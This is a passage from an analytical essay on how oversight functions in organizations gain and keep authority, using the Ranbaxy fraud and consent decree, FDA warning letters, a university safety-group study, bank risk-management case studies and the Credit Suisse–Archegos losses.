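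Even the corrections were unreliable. FDA compared two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Only one set mentioned the refrigerators, and some of the test dates and results differed. Three people had prepared, checked and approved both sets. This is strong evidence that adding signatures does little good if the signers don't look at anything new.

The United States made more serious allegations about a plant at Dewas, where it said Ranbaxy had submitted stability data at least 19 times when it had no samples to test. It also said the 2006 inspection at Paonta Sahib had found that the quality unit there had too few laboratory staff and too little equipment for stability testing. Staff who can't test every sample on time must either report the delay or hide it, so the shortage may explain some of the false dates. Ranbaxy settled this lawsuit without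 admitting or denying the allegations.

Ranbaxy later admitted some of the conduct. Its subsidiary Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013 as part of a $500 million settlement (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). The company admitted that outside consultants it had hired identified the problems in 2003 and 2005.

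In one of the admissions, the company had an accurate test result and sold the drug anyway. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, Ranbaxy USA knew in January 2003 that a batch of its acne drug Sotret had failed a stability test, but kept distributing it for another 13 months. Better records would have helped FDA find out sooner, but they wouldn't have stopped a company that was willing to ignore them.

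The evidence that exposed Ranbaxy mostly came from outside the records that its quality staff approved. Investigators used a guard's logbook and looked inside refrigerators. Dinesh Thakur, who had run an office overseeing data on how Ranbaxy developed and made its drugs, left in 2005 and sued two years later under a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. An approval step therefore needs at least one source of evidence that the business line doesn't produce. For a software release, this could be the server's record of which tests ran.

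FDA had by then imposed its own approval step on Ranbaxy. In September 2008 it began blocking imports from the plants, and in February 2009 it largely suspended its scientific review of applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. But it was willing to let in ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral medicine, because Ranbaxy was the only supplier. It proposed to discuss conditions that would probably include an outside check of every batch. A company's own control function will find it even harder than a regulator does to refuse a product that people can't do without.

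### The approval step that the court ordered

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) required Ranbaxy to open an Office of Data Reliability in the United States and gave the office's head the power to block any drug application from going to FDA. With narrow exceptions, Ranbaxy could not submit applications until the office was working.

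The decree set much stricter requirements for evidence than the old forms did. Before each submission, the head of the office or a deputy had to examine an audit trail, a complete record kept in a closed system that protects the raw data from tampering. Every employee who had produced or processed the data had to certify it. The company also had to open a telephone line so that staff anywhere in the world could report problems anonymously to the head of the office.

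The head reported to the managing director but could also bypass him. The head had to report to the board in person at least once a year, and any finding of false statements had to go to the board's next scheduled meeting. If the head recommended that the managing director discipline someone or withdraw an application, FDA had to be notified within five days, even if the managing director rejected the recommendation.

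The head had 15 days to identify false statements and irregularities, but this limit did little to prevent delay, because it started only after the review of the audit trails was complete and the decree doesn't limit how long that review may take. For submissions that the law required by a certain date, Ranbaxy could send the document first and an independent expert's certification up to 90 days later. FDA didn't have to read the submission until the certification arrived. This is a good way to handle an emergency, because the company can meet its deadline but gains little by skipping the check.

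The decree is good evidence of what government lawyers thought had been missing. It isn't evidence that the new office worked.

### What a powerless quality unit looks like to an inspector

An inspector can't observe a quality unit's authority directly and has to infer it from documents and from what the company released. Sometimes the documents are enough. In August 2026, FDA (2026) told Safrel Pharmaceuticals that it had failed to establish an adequate quality unit, and that the unit's responsibilities were not in writing or fully followed. In a letter to Ava Inc in April, the first violation FDA (2026) listed was inadequate control over computer systems. US regulations require such controls so that only authorised people can change production records. Without them, the quality unit can't be sure that the record it approves is the one that production staff wrote.

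A weak unit may also approve what it should have stopped. *FDA Warning Letter to US Manufacturer Highlights Laboratory Deficiencies* (2026) reports that an August 2025 inspection of a factory in Lynden, Washington, found the company hadn't adequately tested finished drugs for microbes. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* describes a worse case. Inspectors found that a company had released a drug lot despite insect larvae and heavy microbial contamination in the area it was supposed to keep sterile. The company blamed insects getting into sealed monitoring plates, which FDA called an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". The quality unit had to accept that explanation, whether it came from production or from quality itself.

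In other factories the unit helps to make the paperwork look right. *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review* describes a Chinese maker of drug ingredients whose batch records were missing manufacturing data. The quality department had left sticky notes on the records telling operators to fill in the data. A reviewer should ask why the data are missing. Asking operators only to fill in the blanks invited them to make up numbers.

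The clearest sign may be repeated violations. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* reports that FDA found problems at one company similar to those in an August 2023 warning letter. FDA concluded that the company's quality unit "is not able to fully exercise its authority" and told the company to give the unit proper authority and resources. In the larvae case, however, FDA said the unit "failed to exercise its responsibility". The first wording puts the fault mainly with management and the second mainly with the unit, but an outsider can't easily tell the two situations apart. A unit that managers have overruled for years may stop objecting, and will then look negligent.

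FDA warning letters show that a company can release batches that plainly deserved rejection even when its quality unit has full legal power to reject them. Because FDA writes these letters about companies with serious violations, they can't show how common weak quality units are.

### Approval steps without a law behind them

Most security and safety teams have no equivalent of 21 CFR 211.22, though executives can order an approval step, as Microsoft's did when they made security reviews mandatory. These teams can still copy most of the rule's design. The company's release software can block each change by default until a named reviewer approves it, so nobody has to argue for holding it back. The team can publish its criteria, promise an answer within a fixed time, and record every exception with the name of the manager who allowed it.

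The team can't create the same consequence for skipping the step. The closest it can get is to attach the step to something the company already needs from outsiders. If large customers will only sign contracts that promise a security review of each release, a release without one breaches the contract, so the sales department has a reason to defend the review. An insurer's conditions can work the same way. This outside support is limited, because customers are far less likely than FDA to send inspectors, and the company can agree to different terms next year.

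Such a step is usually easy to bypass. A product team can split a large change into several small ones that each score below the threshold, call a launch a pilot, or use the emergency route. Suppose that 12 of the 20 riskiest changes in the worked example go through as emergencies, with a review promised for later. The company can still report that 188 of its 200 changes, or 94%, went through the normal process, even though only eight of the 20 riskiest were fully reviewed. The reviewing team should count exceptions among the riskiest changes separately and check whether the promised reviews happened.

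An executive can also remove the step by changing a policy, perhaps in an afternoon, and is most likely to do so when the step holds up an important product, which is when it might do the most good. The head of a software company can abolish a review this way, whereas the head of a drug company has to keep the quality unit even when it is inconvenient, and can at most cut its resources, pressure it or mislead it.

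Delay therefore threatens the approval step's survival as well as slowing the business. Under the three-reviewer policy in the worked example, every product team waits about a week and a half for every change, so every product manager has a reason to want the step removed. Under the selective policy, most changes wait little more than a day, and the long delays fall on 20 changes whose risks the security team can explain. A security team without legal backing will often do better with the selective policy, even if it has the budget to review everything.

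## Doing routine work and building tools that other staff rely on

Executives will probably hesitate longer to cut a team that does chores for other staff, or makes something those staff use every week, than to abolish an approval step. Staff who would miss the team have a reason to defend it, and they may be more willing to do what it asks. The most detailed evidence comes from Huising's comparison of two groups of compliance specialists at an American university. Most of the rest comes from field studies of risk managers.

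### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

The university, which Huising calls Eastern, had more than 500 research laboratories. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. Huising followed both groups five days a week for four months, then went back several days a month for another 22 months.

A laboratory needed a university license for either kind of material, and the specialists guided researchers through the application. Most specialists had master's degrees, and a few had doctorates. The two groups differed in who did the routine work.

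| Task | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licenses, training and advice | Did it themselves | Did it themselves |
| Collecting waste | Did it themselves | Left it to a contractor and the laboratories |
| Supplying bins, bags and safety equipment | Delivered them | Left laboratories to buy their own |
| Cleaning up large spills | Did it themselves | Brought in a contractor |
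| Inspecting laboratories | At least every two weeks | Once a year |

The difference began with the groups' founders, who started work in 1949 and 1977, when only a handful of laboratories used either material. Neither group changed its habits as the number of laboratories grew to well over 100 for the physicists and well over 200 for the biosafety officers. Similar groups at other universities divide the work in various ways, so the materials did not require either approach.

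This makes the comparison unusually good, because popular and unpopular control functions usually differ in their rules, staff and the people they deal with. At Eastern, the same researchers in 71 laboratories were reacting to both functions.

### How collecting waste produced authority

The chores took the physicists into the laboratories often and without an appointment, where they learned things that weren't in any document. One physicist, who had worked at Eastern for 40 years, watched for tension and more often visited the laboratories where it was high, because people about to publish made mistakes. The physicists knew who was new and who had slept through the training. They also knew which researchers they had to threaten and which they could just tease in front of colleagues.

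The biosafety officers learned about laboratories by reading research plans, web pages and journal articles. They knew the science well but knew less about daily practice. When a graduate student asked one officer how to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a common problem, the officer gave the wrong answer. Another officer was surprised to find a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge and went straight to the professor in charge. By contrast, a physicist who found a coffee cup would speak to the researcher on the spot, and could tell whether the cup was a lapse or a habit.

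The physicists knew what laboratories needed, so they could do favors for them. At one meeting about moving several laboratories, administrators and professors spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire expensive outsiders to move their chemical and biological materials. A physicist then took about five minutes to explain that if the laboratories stopped using their radioactive materials two days before the move, the physicists would check, pack and move everything. A professor at the meeting later became much more welcoming. On another occasion, the physicists lent their own laboratory to a demanding professor during building work, and he gave them useful information about his colleagues in return. The biosafety officers tended to leave the work to the laboratories. One spent 90 minutes explaining the requirements to the manager of a new institute, who left with a list of 19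 things to do.

The physicists could also correct people privately. One found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, which is a serious hazard. The researcher insisted that the training had taught this. The physicist heard the complaint out, left the right container, told the researcher to move the needles, and had the laboratory retrained within a week. No manager heard about it. The biosafety officers found similar mistakes at annual inspections and formally reprimanded people who were often confused about the rules.

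Regular visits also gave researchers someone to direct their anger at. Both groups required laboratories to keep their doors closed, which researchers hated because they often went in and out with their hands full. The physicists listened, agreed that the rule was a nuisance, and kept asking researchers to close the doors. Their sympathy was believable because the physicists had to get carts and packages through the same doors.

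None of this earned the physicists respect. Researchers called them a nuisance and joked about them after they left, and one professor introduced a physicist as someone who had come to talk about "some bullshit". But researchers relied on the physicists for practical help, and most would at least try to follow a rule when the physicist asking had recently cleaned up a spill for them.

### How complaints cost the biosafety officers control

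For decades, the difference between the groups had no visible consequences. Then the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern in 1999. It found no major violations, but nobody could explain to the inspectors how the university kept its laboratories within the rules. Eastern agreed to create a management system that would move everyday responsibility to the academic departments. The new managers needed the specialists to write down what they knew, but both groups only pretended to do so.

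The managers could get around this through researchers' complaints. Huising recorded seven complaints about the physicists, who settled all of them inside the laboratories, and 13 about the biosafety officers, 11 of which reached managers. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the complaints weren't independent, since several were about waste.

Once a complaint reached a manager, the biosafety officers usually had to write a standard procedure to answer it. Other people could then check the officers' advice against the procedure, or follow the procedure without asking them, and the departments took over much of the oversight. Managers took the job of collecting needles and broken glass away from the officers entirely and gave it to the physicists, who asked for more staff and money in return.

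The rule about doors shows that the content of a rule sometimes matters little. When researchers complained about the biosafety officers' version, the departments' safety coordinators asked which regulation required it. The officers admitted that none did and that they had relied on their professional judgment, and the university dropped the rule. Researchers had the same complaint about the physicists' version but never raised it outside the laboratory.

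### What the Eastern study leaves open

Huising measured complaints and control over work, not safety. Until the management system arrived, the university's records showed no difference between the groups in accidents or failures. The study is therefore good evidence of how a control function keeps its authority, but not that the physicists' laboratories were safer.

Some of the practices that kept managers away from the physicists might have made the university less safe. One physicist saw it as an advantage that there was "no record" when they fixed a problem. But 70 other laboratories could have learned from a near miss such as a contaminated needle in the wrong bin, and if several laboratories made the same mistake, the training was probably at fault. A team that copies the physicists should keep its own log of these cases, without names if necessary. The written procedures that weakened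 the biosafety officers may also have helped the researchers, who had been asking for clear instructions.

University professors have far higher status than safety staff and unusual freedom to run their laboratories as they like, so the specialists had to win them over. Most company employees don't have that position, though traders and star engineers have a similar one. Huising suspects that expertise alone is usually enough with people of lower status. Complaints hurt the biosafety officers only because the new system collected them and passed them to people who could act on them.

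The stakes for the other side were mostly small as well. Closing a door or sorting needles takes a researcher minutes. A favor may well win that sort of cooperation, but it is much less likely to persuade an executive to delay a product worth millions. The invented security team, which won most arguments about short delays and lost most about long ones, might find that being helpful improved its results only on short delays, where it was already doing well.

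### The cost in staff time

Frequent visits take a lot of staff time. Visiting 100 laboratories every two weeks means 2,600 visits a year. If each takes an hour, including the walk, that is the working time of about one and a half people. Annual inspections of the same length would take 100 hours. The biosafety officers had twice as many laboratories and would have needed about three people for the visits alone. Eastern was willing to pay for that staff time. If a security team of three in a company of 2,000 made visits this often, it would have little time left for work that needs its expertise.

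A small team therefore has to choose which routine tasks to take on, and the best ones are probably those that help it learn what other staff are doing. A junior biosafety officer at Eastern discovered laboratories using pathogens without his group's knowledge because the waste contractor found needle boxes outside them for the first time. A senior colleague saw no need to look for laboratories this way, since they had to register anyway. The junior officer was right, because a safety group most needs to find the laboratories that fail to register. For the same reason, a security team might keep the job of setting up accounts for new projects and hand over password resets, from which it learns almost nothing.

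Routine work is also hard on the staff who do it. The physicists looked less like professionals than the biosafety officers did, and some researchers treated them badly. New researchers arrived every year, so the physicists had to keep earning respect from scratch. A company that hires highly qualified safety staff and asks them to spend half their time on support work can expect some of them to leave.

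### Saxon and Anglo

A report or a planning method can reach managers whom a small team has no time to visit. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) studied two British banks over five years, with particular attention to "toolmaking" (adopting, using and reworking tools). They describe an internal market in which accountants, planners and risk managers compete for executives' attention. Earlier research had used the organization chart and personal connections to explain who won that attention, and Hall and colleagues argue that tools matter too.

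The same researchers described the banks for managers in *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), calling them Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had equal formal standing, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people outside Anglo's specialist areas noticed what its group did. Saxon's CRO was the one who recalled taking over an irrelevant department, so the group hadn't simply inherited its position.

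Mikes and colleagues attribute the difference to four skills. Saxon's risk managers kept looking, inside and outside the bank, for important problems where they could apply their expertise ("trailblazing"). They turned that expertise into tools such as a quarterly risk report ("toolmaking"). They put business managers' insights into the tools ("teamwork"), and they made sure people without their training could understand the findings ("translation"). Anglo's risk managers were strong in only some of these skills.

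Saxon's group took advice on its tools but kept control of how they worked, which was probably important. Managers may not read a report that a risk team writes alone, but if they write it themselves, they no longer need the team and can quietly leave out whatever embarrasses them. A quarterly report also has an advantage over a special warning, because the risk team doesn't have to decide each time whether a problem is serious enough to interrupt someone.

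With only two banks to compare, it is easy to find skills that one group had and the other lacked, and a third bank might not fit the pattern. Influence also makes these skills easier to practice. Managers are more likely to share their insights with a group that is already influential, so some of the teamwork at Saxon may have resulted from the group's standing. The researchers don't strictly require all four skills, and say that two can be enough in some situations.

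### Two risk chiefs with tiny staffs

A small team can build tools that other staff rely on. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) follows risk management at a Canadian power company and a toy maker, given the pseudonyms Electroworks and Magic Toys. Each chief risk officer (CRO) had a team of one or two people. Late in the study, both companies moved the CRO one or two steps further from the chief executive, and neither CRO lost influence. This is some evidence that a useful tool can make up for a lower rank.

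Electroworks first hired consultants for its risk management. Four firms in succession each interviewed people, mapped the risks and charged, by the chief risk officer's account, a quarter of a million dollars, but nothing changed afterwards. The company then gave the job to Robert Lewis (a pseudonym), the head of internal audit. He kept the two roles separate partly by wearing a labelled baseball cap at meetings to show which one he was there for.

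Lewis ran workshops in which managers rated each risk for its impact, its likelihood and the strength of the existing controls. They voted anonymously, discussed the result and voted again until they agreed. Anonymous voting makes it easier for a junior manager to rate a risk higher than the boss does. The risk team supplied the method and drew the risk map, but left the rating and debate to the managers who ran the business.

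The more powerful tool was for dividing up the investment budget. Lewis's team and the investment planning department designed templates in which engineers estimated what a program would cost and how much risk it would remove. The company ranked programs by the risk removed per dollar, which it called "bang for the buck". Suppose clearing trees near power lines costs $1 million and removes 40 points of risk, while a new transformer costs $5 million and removes 100. The trees score 40 points per million dollars and the transformer 20, so the trees come first even though the transformer removes more risk in total. Engineers who wanted money now had to describe risk in the risk team's terms.

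By 2004 engineers and executives used the method so fluently that Electroworks dissolved the investment planning department but kept the risk team and the method. The number of workshops fell from 40 or 50 in the early phase to between five and 12 later. A tool can therefore free up a small team's time once other people have learned to use it. But the investment planners had also challenged the engineers' estimates. Somebody still needs to do that, because programs that remove more risk are more likely to get funded, which gives engineers a reason to exaggerate the risks.

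Other departments at Magic Toys already handled currency risk, workplace safety, insurance and computer security, so Carl Hirschman (also a pseudonym) took on only strategic risks, which nobody managed systematically. He started with a spreadsheet for listing risks and opportunities. A scenario exercise failed in 2009, but scenario planning became a regular part of the work from 2010. Mikes notes that both men admitted their failures freely and treated their work as unfinished, which probably made it easier for colleagues to ask for changes.

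Neither company was a bank, and Mikes chose them because their risk chiefs had succeeded. Many other modest risk chiefs may have built their own spreadsheets and been ignored.

### Banks where measurement spread

The tools at Electroworks organized people's judgments, while many banks built tools meant to replace much of that judgment with measurement. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, compared how far seven of these banks went. She interviewed people between 2001 and 2010 and gave the banks invented names or letters. At Fraser Bank and Banks A, B and C, risk officers measured as much as they could. Risk officers at Goethebank and Banks D and E used models but trusted them less.

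Fraser's main tool was "economic capital", an estimate of the largest loss a business is likely to suffer in a year, at a chosen level of probability. The bank charged each business unit for the capital that its risks required and based pay largely on the profit left over. Suppose a unit earns $100 million, has economic capital of $500 million, and is charged 10%. Its adjusted profit is $50 million. If the risk team raises the estimate to $800 million, its adjusted profit drops to $20 million, even though its earnings haven't changed. Because the team's estimates affected pay, business units had a strong reason to pay attention to it.

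People can also have a strong reason to fight a new tool. When Fraser's economic capital team proposed a new method in the mid-1990s, the bank's fastest-growing and most profitable unit rejected the estimates as far too high. The argument lasted two years. The unit's experts said the method was too unusual to trust and the head of the team was pursuing a vendetta. The head, who had been presenting the method at conferences as leading-edge, eventually left the bank along with the rest of the team.

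Fraser's next attempt worked. The new head of economic capital came from the unit that had defeated the previous head, and a steering group included the most powerful business units. They agreed on a method about as sophisticated as the industry average. It raised the estimates for all divisions without singling any out, and everyone approved it in November 2002. Getting agreement probably made the tool less accurate. The risk team may have wanted to charge the fast-growing unit more, but it gained a measure that affected everybody's pay, which the better method had not done.

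### Banks where judgment prevailed

Goethebank's chief risk officer had about 30 staff at headquarters. He calculated economic capital, but thought the most important risks, such as having the wrong strategy, were ones nobody could measure. He influenced executives mainly by setting the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee. Similar meetings at the bank's insurance business were scheduled to spend 15 to 30 minutes on the numbers and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics, which managers and invited experts discussed.

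Bank E relied on judgment too, but its risk officers had to sign off on every large loan. One officer recalled turning down a sugar company whose accounts looked excellent, because the company depended entirely on government subsidies. The subsidies later ended and the company failed. But the officer chose this example, and loans that the bank wrongly refused are much less likely to come up in an interview.

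Mikes found that measurement made a risk function more distinct and independent, but that risk managers who were sceptical of models had more influence over strategy. Bank C is a partial exception. During the financial crisis its CRO, a model enthusiast, began each day with a list of the nine positions that could cost the bank the most. He accepted that some of the figures might be wrong, because checking them properly would have taken months. The list got him into the board's discussions, and by 2010 many people expected him to become chief executive.

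### When a popular tool replaces judgment

A successful tool can narrow what its makers feel responsible for. Banks A and B both lost heavily in the crisis. Bank A's CRO had reported trends in each product's expected losses to the board, and didn't think it was his job to discuss what might happen if the whole environment changed. At Bank B, the director in charge of risk methods said afterwards that the models hadn't failed, but that people hadn't been imaginative enough about what could go wrong. The director hadn't made or suggested the decisions, because "it's not my job".

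As Kaplan and Mikes report, critics such as the writer Nassim Taleb point out that almost all financial risk models failed to signal the huge losses of the financial crisis. People then lost confidence in the risk managers who used them. A function that owes its standing to one tool can lose that standing when the tool fails.

Distrusting the numbers can also delay action. In 2002, during a crisis among European insurers, Goethebank's economic capital team noticed that the share portfolio of the bank's insurance business was getting riskier. The model was right, but the bank's sceptical culture made it easier to ignore, and managers took corrective action only after losses appeared in the accounts.

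Mikes's evidence is mostly what risk officers said about themselves, so it is a better guide to how they saw their jobs than to which approach saved more money. A sensible compromise would be to report the measurements briefly and reserve time at the same meeting for risks the tool leaves out, as the Goethebank schedules did. The risk team should also say in advance what would make the tool unreliable. Bank A's loss estimates, for example, assumed that borrowers would default in roughly the same pattern as in the past.

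### Secure defaults

An information-security team can do routine work for other staff and give them a tool at the same time by building a secure default, a ready-made component that is safe unless somebody deliberately changes it. The internal service, for example, accepted requests without checking who sent them. If the security team had supplied a template for new services with that check already switched on, the programmers would have started from it and not had to write the check themselves.

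As an example with invented figures, suppose a company builds 50 new services a year, and each team spends three days writing its own security check. The checks take 150 staff days a year, and if one team in ten gets its check wrong, five services are flawed. The security team spends 60 days building a template for the check and 40 days a year maintaining it. If 45 teams adopt the template, they save 135 days a year, and the security team can look closely at the five services whose teams still write their own checks.

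The company saves a net 35 days in the first year and 95 days in each later year. However, the security team does all the extra work while other departments get the savings, so the team will look more expensive to a manager who looks only at the security budget. The team should count the hours it saves programmers and ask the programmers' managers to confirm the figure, preferably before the next budget.

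A default also changes when people deal with the security team. Programmers who meet the team only when it blocks a release will probably think of the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs it, as the person who says no. Similarly, according to *City firms embrace new look CROs research suggests*, from City St George's, people in London's financial firms once saw the CRO's staff as the "no team", but CROs now have a reputation for helping firms grow as well as protecting them. The Lord Mayor of London supported the research as part of a campaign for growth, so it may be a little too positive. A programmer who has saved three days by using the security team's template has a reason to think better of the CISO and may be more willing to ask for advice early.

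But programmers have no reason to talk to the security team when a template works well, and the physicists at Eastern learned which laboratories to worry about by talking to people. The security team can recover some of this contact by answering questions about the template directly instead of passing them to a help desk, and by asking anyone who switches the check off to explain why. The explanations will show where the default doesn't fit people's work. If half the teams are switching it off, the problem is probably more with the template than with the programmers.

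Helping other staff can make it harder for a safety or compliance team to refuse them. A security team that spends most of its week helping programmers, for example, may be reluctant to block their releases. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, by Mikes, asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions or business partners".

The biggest technical danger is that everyone now depends on the same component. When 50 teams write their own checks, their mistakes differ, and an attacker has to find them one at a time. A mistake in the template affects 45 services at once, and 135 after three years. The template therefore needs much more thorough testing than any single service, ideally by people who didn't build it. The team also needs a way to send corrections to every service automatically. Otherwise it will have to ask 45 teams to install each fix while attackers look for services that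 still lack it.

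## Building alliances with managers, engineers and directors

Favors and templates help most with small requests. To delay a company's biggest launch, a control function usually needs support from people whose opinions matter more to the chief executive than its own.

### What each ally can give

| Ally | What they can give | What limits the help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line managers | Early news of plans and problems | They may lose time or sales if the function acts on it |
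| Engineers | Credibility with other technical staff | They care most about hazards that also threaten their own work |
| Legal and finance staff | Access to the contract and budget reviews that large projects have to pass | Their own job is to limit liability or spending |
| Internal audit | Findings that management didn't write | It can't order anyone to act on them |
| Directors | Protection, and questions that executives have to answer | They mostly see what executives send them |
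| Customers and insurers | Demands the company must meet to make a sale or get cover | They may settle for a completed questionnaire |

The best first ally depends on what the function lacks. The hypothetical security team that missed six of its company's ten largest launches lacks access. It could start with whoever approves launch budgets, since that person probably knew about all ten launches months in advance. A team that attends every meeting but loses the technical arguments would do better to start with a respected engineer.

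Allies also influence people who never look into the issue themselves. *Ethics and Compliance Programs in a Changing Business Paradigm* (Hernández-Cuadra, 2024) draws on research into how employees decide whether a company practice deserves their support. Employees sometimes evaluate the practice carefully, but they often go by whether people in authority and their colleagues accept it. A programmer who sees the company's best engineer ask for a security review may therefore ask for one too.

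Engineers are most likely to help when a hazard threatens something they already care about. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) draws on 17 months of observation in a bioscience laboratory. The scientists followed safety rules strictly, and demanded that colleagues did too, when the hazard could also ruin experiments and damage trust within the group. They used their discretion when a rule mainly protected people's bodies or the environment. They also wrote their own rules for threats to their work that the law didn't cover. A security team could look for security hazards that also threaten engineers' work. For example, a service that accepts requests from anyone can also receive junk data from another team's faulty program, which gives its engineers their own reason to fix the service. But the scientists kept control of how the rules worked in practice, and engineers who adopt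 a security rule for their own reasons may drop the parts they don't need.

### Getting an issue onto senior managers' agenda

Executives have time for only a few of the issues their staff think are important. In *Selling Issues to Top Management*, Dutton and Ashford (1993) gave the name "issue selling" to what people below top management do to win executives' attention for an issue. The paper is theoretical and treats sellers as choosing how to describe the issue, whom to involve, and whether to raise it formally or in private. Selling an issue also puts the seller's reputation at risk.

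*Moves That Matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) analyzed 82 accounts of issue selling by managers. The managers described tying an issue to goals that executives already had, bringing in other people, and choosing their moment. They needed to know who had influence, how people normally made proposals, and what the organization's leaders were trying to achieve. A newly hired safety chief has little of this knowledge, which is another reason to find allies among people who have worked at the company for years.

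Suppose the reviewer who found the service that doesn't check who is calling it wants the company to fix all such services. A memo to the head of engineering the night before a release will probably fail. The reviewer could instead ask two respected engineers to estimate the work, ask the sales team which customers have raised this kind of flaw, and take a plan that includes the estimate to the meeting that sets next quarter's priorities. By then the head of engineering may have heard about the problem from three people outside the security team.

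The interview evidence is weaker than it looks, because people tend to credit their successes to their own skill and blame their failures on the boss. The accounts also can't show whether the issues deserved attention. And a control function can't always wait for a good moment to raise a problem. If a product with a dangerous flaw ships on Thursday, the reviewer has to raise it now, even if the head of engineering is in a bad mood.

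### How ethics officers win acceptance

Ethics and compliance officers, who are responsible for lawful and ethical conduct across a company, find it especially hard to win support. In *Legitimating the legitimate*, Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) found from interviews with 40 officers that most were hired because outsiders had lost confidence in the company, and that they then struggled to be accepted inside it. Some conditions in the company made acceptance easier, but the officers also deliberately worked to gain it.

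Some officers avoided the word "ethics" as a tactic and talked about integrity or business principles instead, according to *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017). Others justified their budgets with figures, such as how many staff they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline received. Den Nieuwenboer pointed out that these figures are ambiguous, since more calls could mean that staff trust the hotline or that there is more misconduct. An officer who uses such a measure should say beforehand what a rise would mean, because a skeptical finance director may otherwise assume it shows more misconduct.

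As Hernández-Cuadra describes the 2014 study, officers also tried to build good relationships with the people judging them, partly to keep them from becoming opponents. Hernández-Cuadra, who worked in compliance for almost 20 years before writing her dissertation, distinguishes three questions that employees may ask about a compliance practice: what they get out of it, whether it treats them fairly, and whether it is right. She recalls a personal assistant completing the compulsory online ethics training for a senior executive. A compliance officer who lets this pass may keep the executive as an ally, but everyone who hears about it learns that the rules apply only to junior staff.

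Ethics officers have a harder time building alliances because they may one day have to investigate an ally. *Growth through ethical identity work*, by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, found that other staff saw ethics officers as threatening and that the officers felt threatened in return.

The 2014 study relied on the officers' own accounts, which are good evidence of what they tried but much weaker evidence that they persuaded their colleagues. The study also doesn't show that misconduct fell.

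### Moral and commercial arguments

The officers who avoided "the e-word" evidently thought a commercial argument was safer. Mayer, Ong and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *The Money or the Morals?*, which looked at employees trying to get their companies to act on social issues. Across three studies, moral language worked better than economic language, but only when employees tied it to the company's own values or mission, apparently because managers then expected to feel guilty about refusing.

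These were social issues, and a manager may find it easier to act on guilt when the sacrifice is modest than when it means delaying the main product by a month. But the finding fits the ethics officers' experience better than it first seems to. "Integrity" is often an official company value, so an officer who invokes it may be making a moral argument in the company's own words.

A purely commercial argument for fixing a flaw works only when the fix costs the company less than the flaw would. Suppose a flaw would cost the company $2 million on average if nobody fixed it. If the fix delays the launch at a cost of $1 million, the commercial case for fixing it is easy to make. If the next launch has the same flaw but the delay would cost $3 million, the same reasoning favors launching without the fix, although customers might suffer losses that never appear in the company's accounts. A team that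 has only ever talked about money then has no other argument to make. It is probably best to lead with the commercial case when it is strong, and to keep ready a second argument based on a promise the company has already made, such as a public commitment to protect customers' data.

### What happened when personnel departments stopped citing the law

Many American employers changed how they justified their personnel departments. From the 1960s, federal laws gave employees new rights to equal treatment, safe workplaces and secure benefits, but often left employers unsure how to comply. In *The Strength of a Weak State*, Dobbin and Sutton (1998) studied 279 organizations and found that these laws led employers to create specialist departments for personnel, equal opportunity, safety and benefits. Vague law can help a control function because executives need someone to tell them what would satisfy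 a court. Managers later stopped linking these departments to the law and defended them as good for efficiency, under the name of human resources management.

The departments survived, but it is less clear whether they kept their original purpose. In *Internal Dispute Resolution*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1993) interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies. The handlers tended to treat the complaints as ordinary management problems, such as a clash between an employee and a supervisor. This may have settled many disputes, but it did not address whether anyone's rights had been violated.

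Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) measured results more directly in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, using data from 708 private workplaces to see which programs were followed by more women and Black employees in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did the most, while training managers about diversity and evaluating them on it did the least. So the programs still served some of the law's purpose, mainly where someone was responsible for the outcome it was meant to change. A safety team that starts describing its work as "quality" or "customer trust" can protect its original purpose in a similar way by continuing to report how many serious hazards reached customers.

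### Credit Suisse and Archegos

The biggest danger of an alliance is that the control function stops objecting. Archegos Capital Management, a Credit Suisse client, invested the money of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion. It had earned $16 million from Archegos in 2020. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, drew on more than 80 interviews. It found no fraud by the bank's staff and concluded that they had all the information they needed to see the danger.

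Archegos made most of its bets through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on chosen shares and Archegos owed the bank any losses. The bank held a deposit, called initial margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for easier terms, and the bank cut the standard margin from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars. If Archegos put down $7.5 million on $100 million of shares and the shares doubled in value, the same deposit covered only 3.75% of the position. By September 2020 the average margin on its swaps was 5.9%.

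A risk team inside the business and an independent credit risk management team both watched the Archegos account. Credit risk management set the limits and used two main measures. "Potential exposure" estimated how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. The scenario measure estimated the loss if share prices suddenly crashed.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Limit | Exposure |
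| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Potential exposure | $20 million | More than $200 million |
| July 22 | Severe crash (30% fall in developed markets) | $250 million | $828 million |
| August | Potential exposure | $20 million | Almost $530 million |
| September 1 | "Bad Week" (20% fall in developed markets) | $250 million | Almost $500 million |

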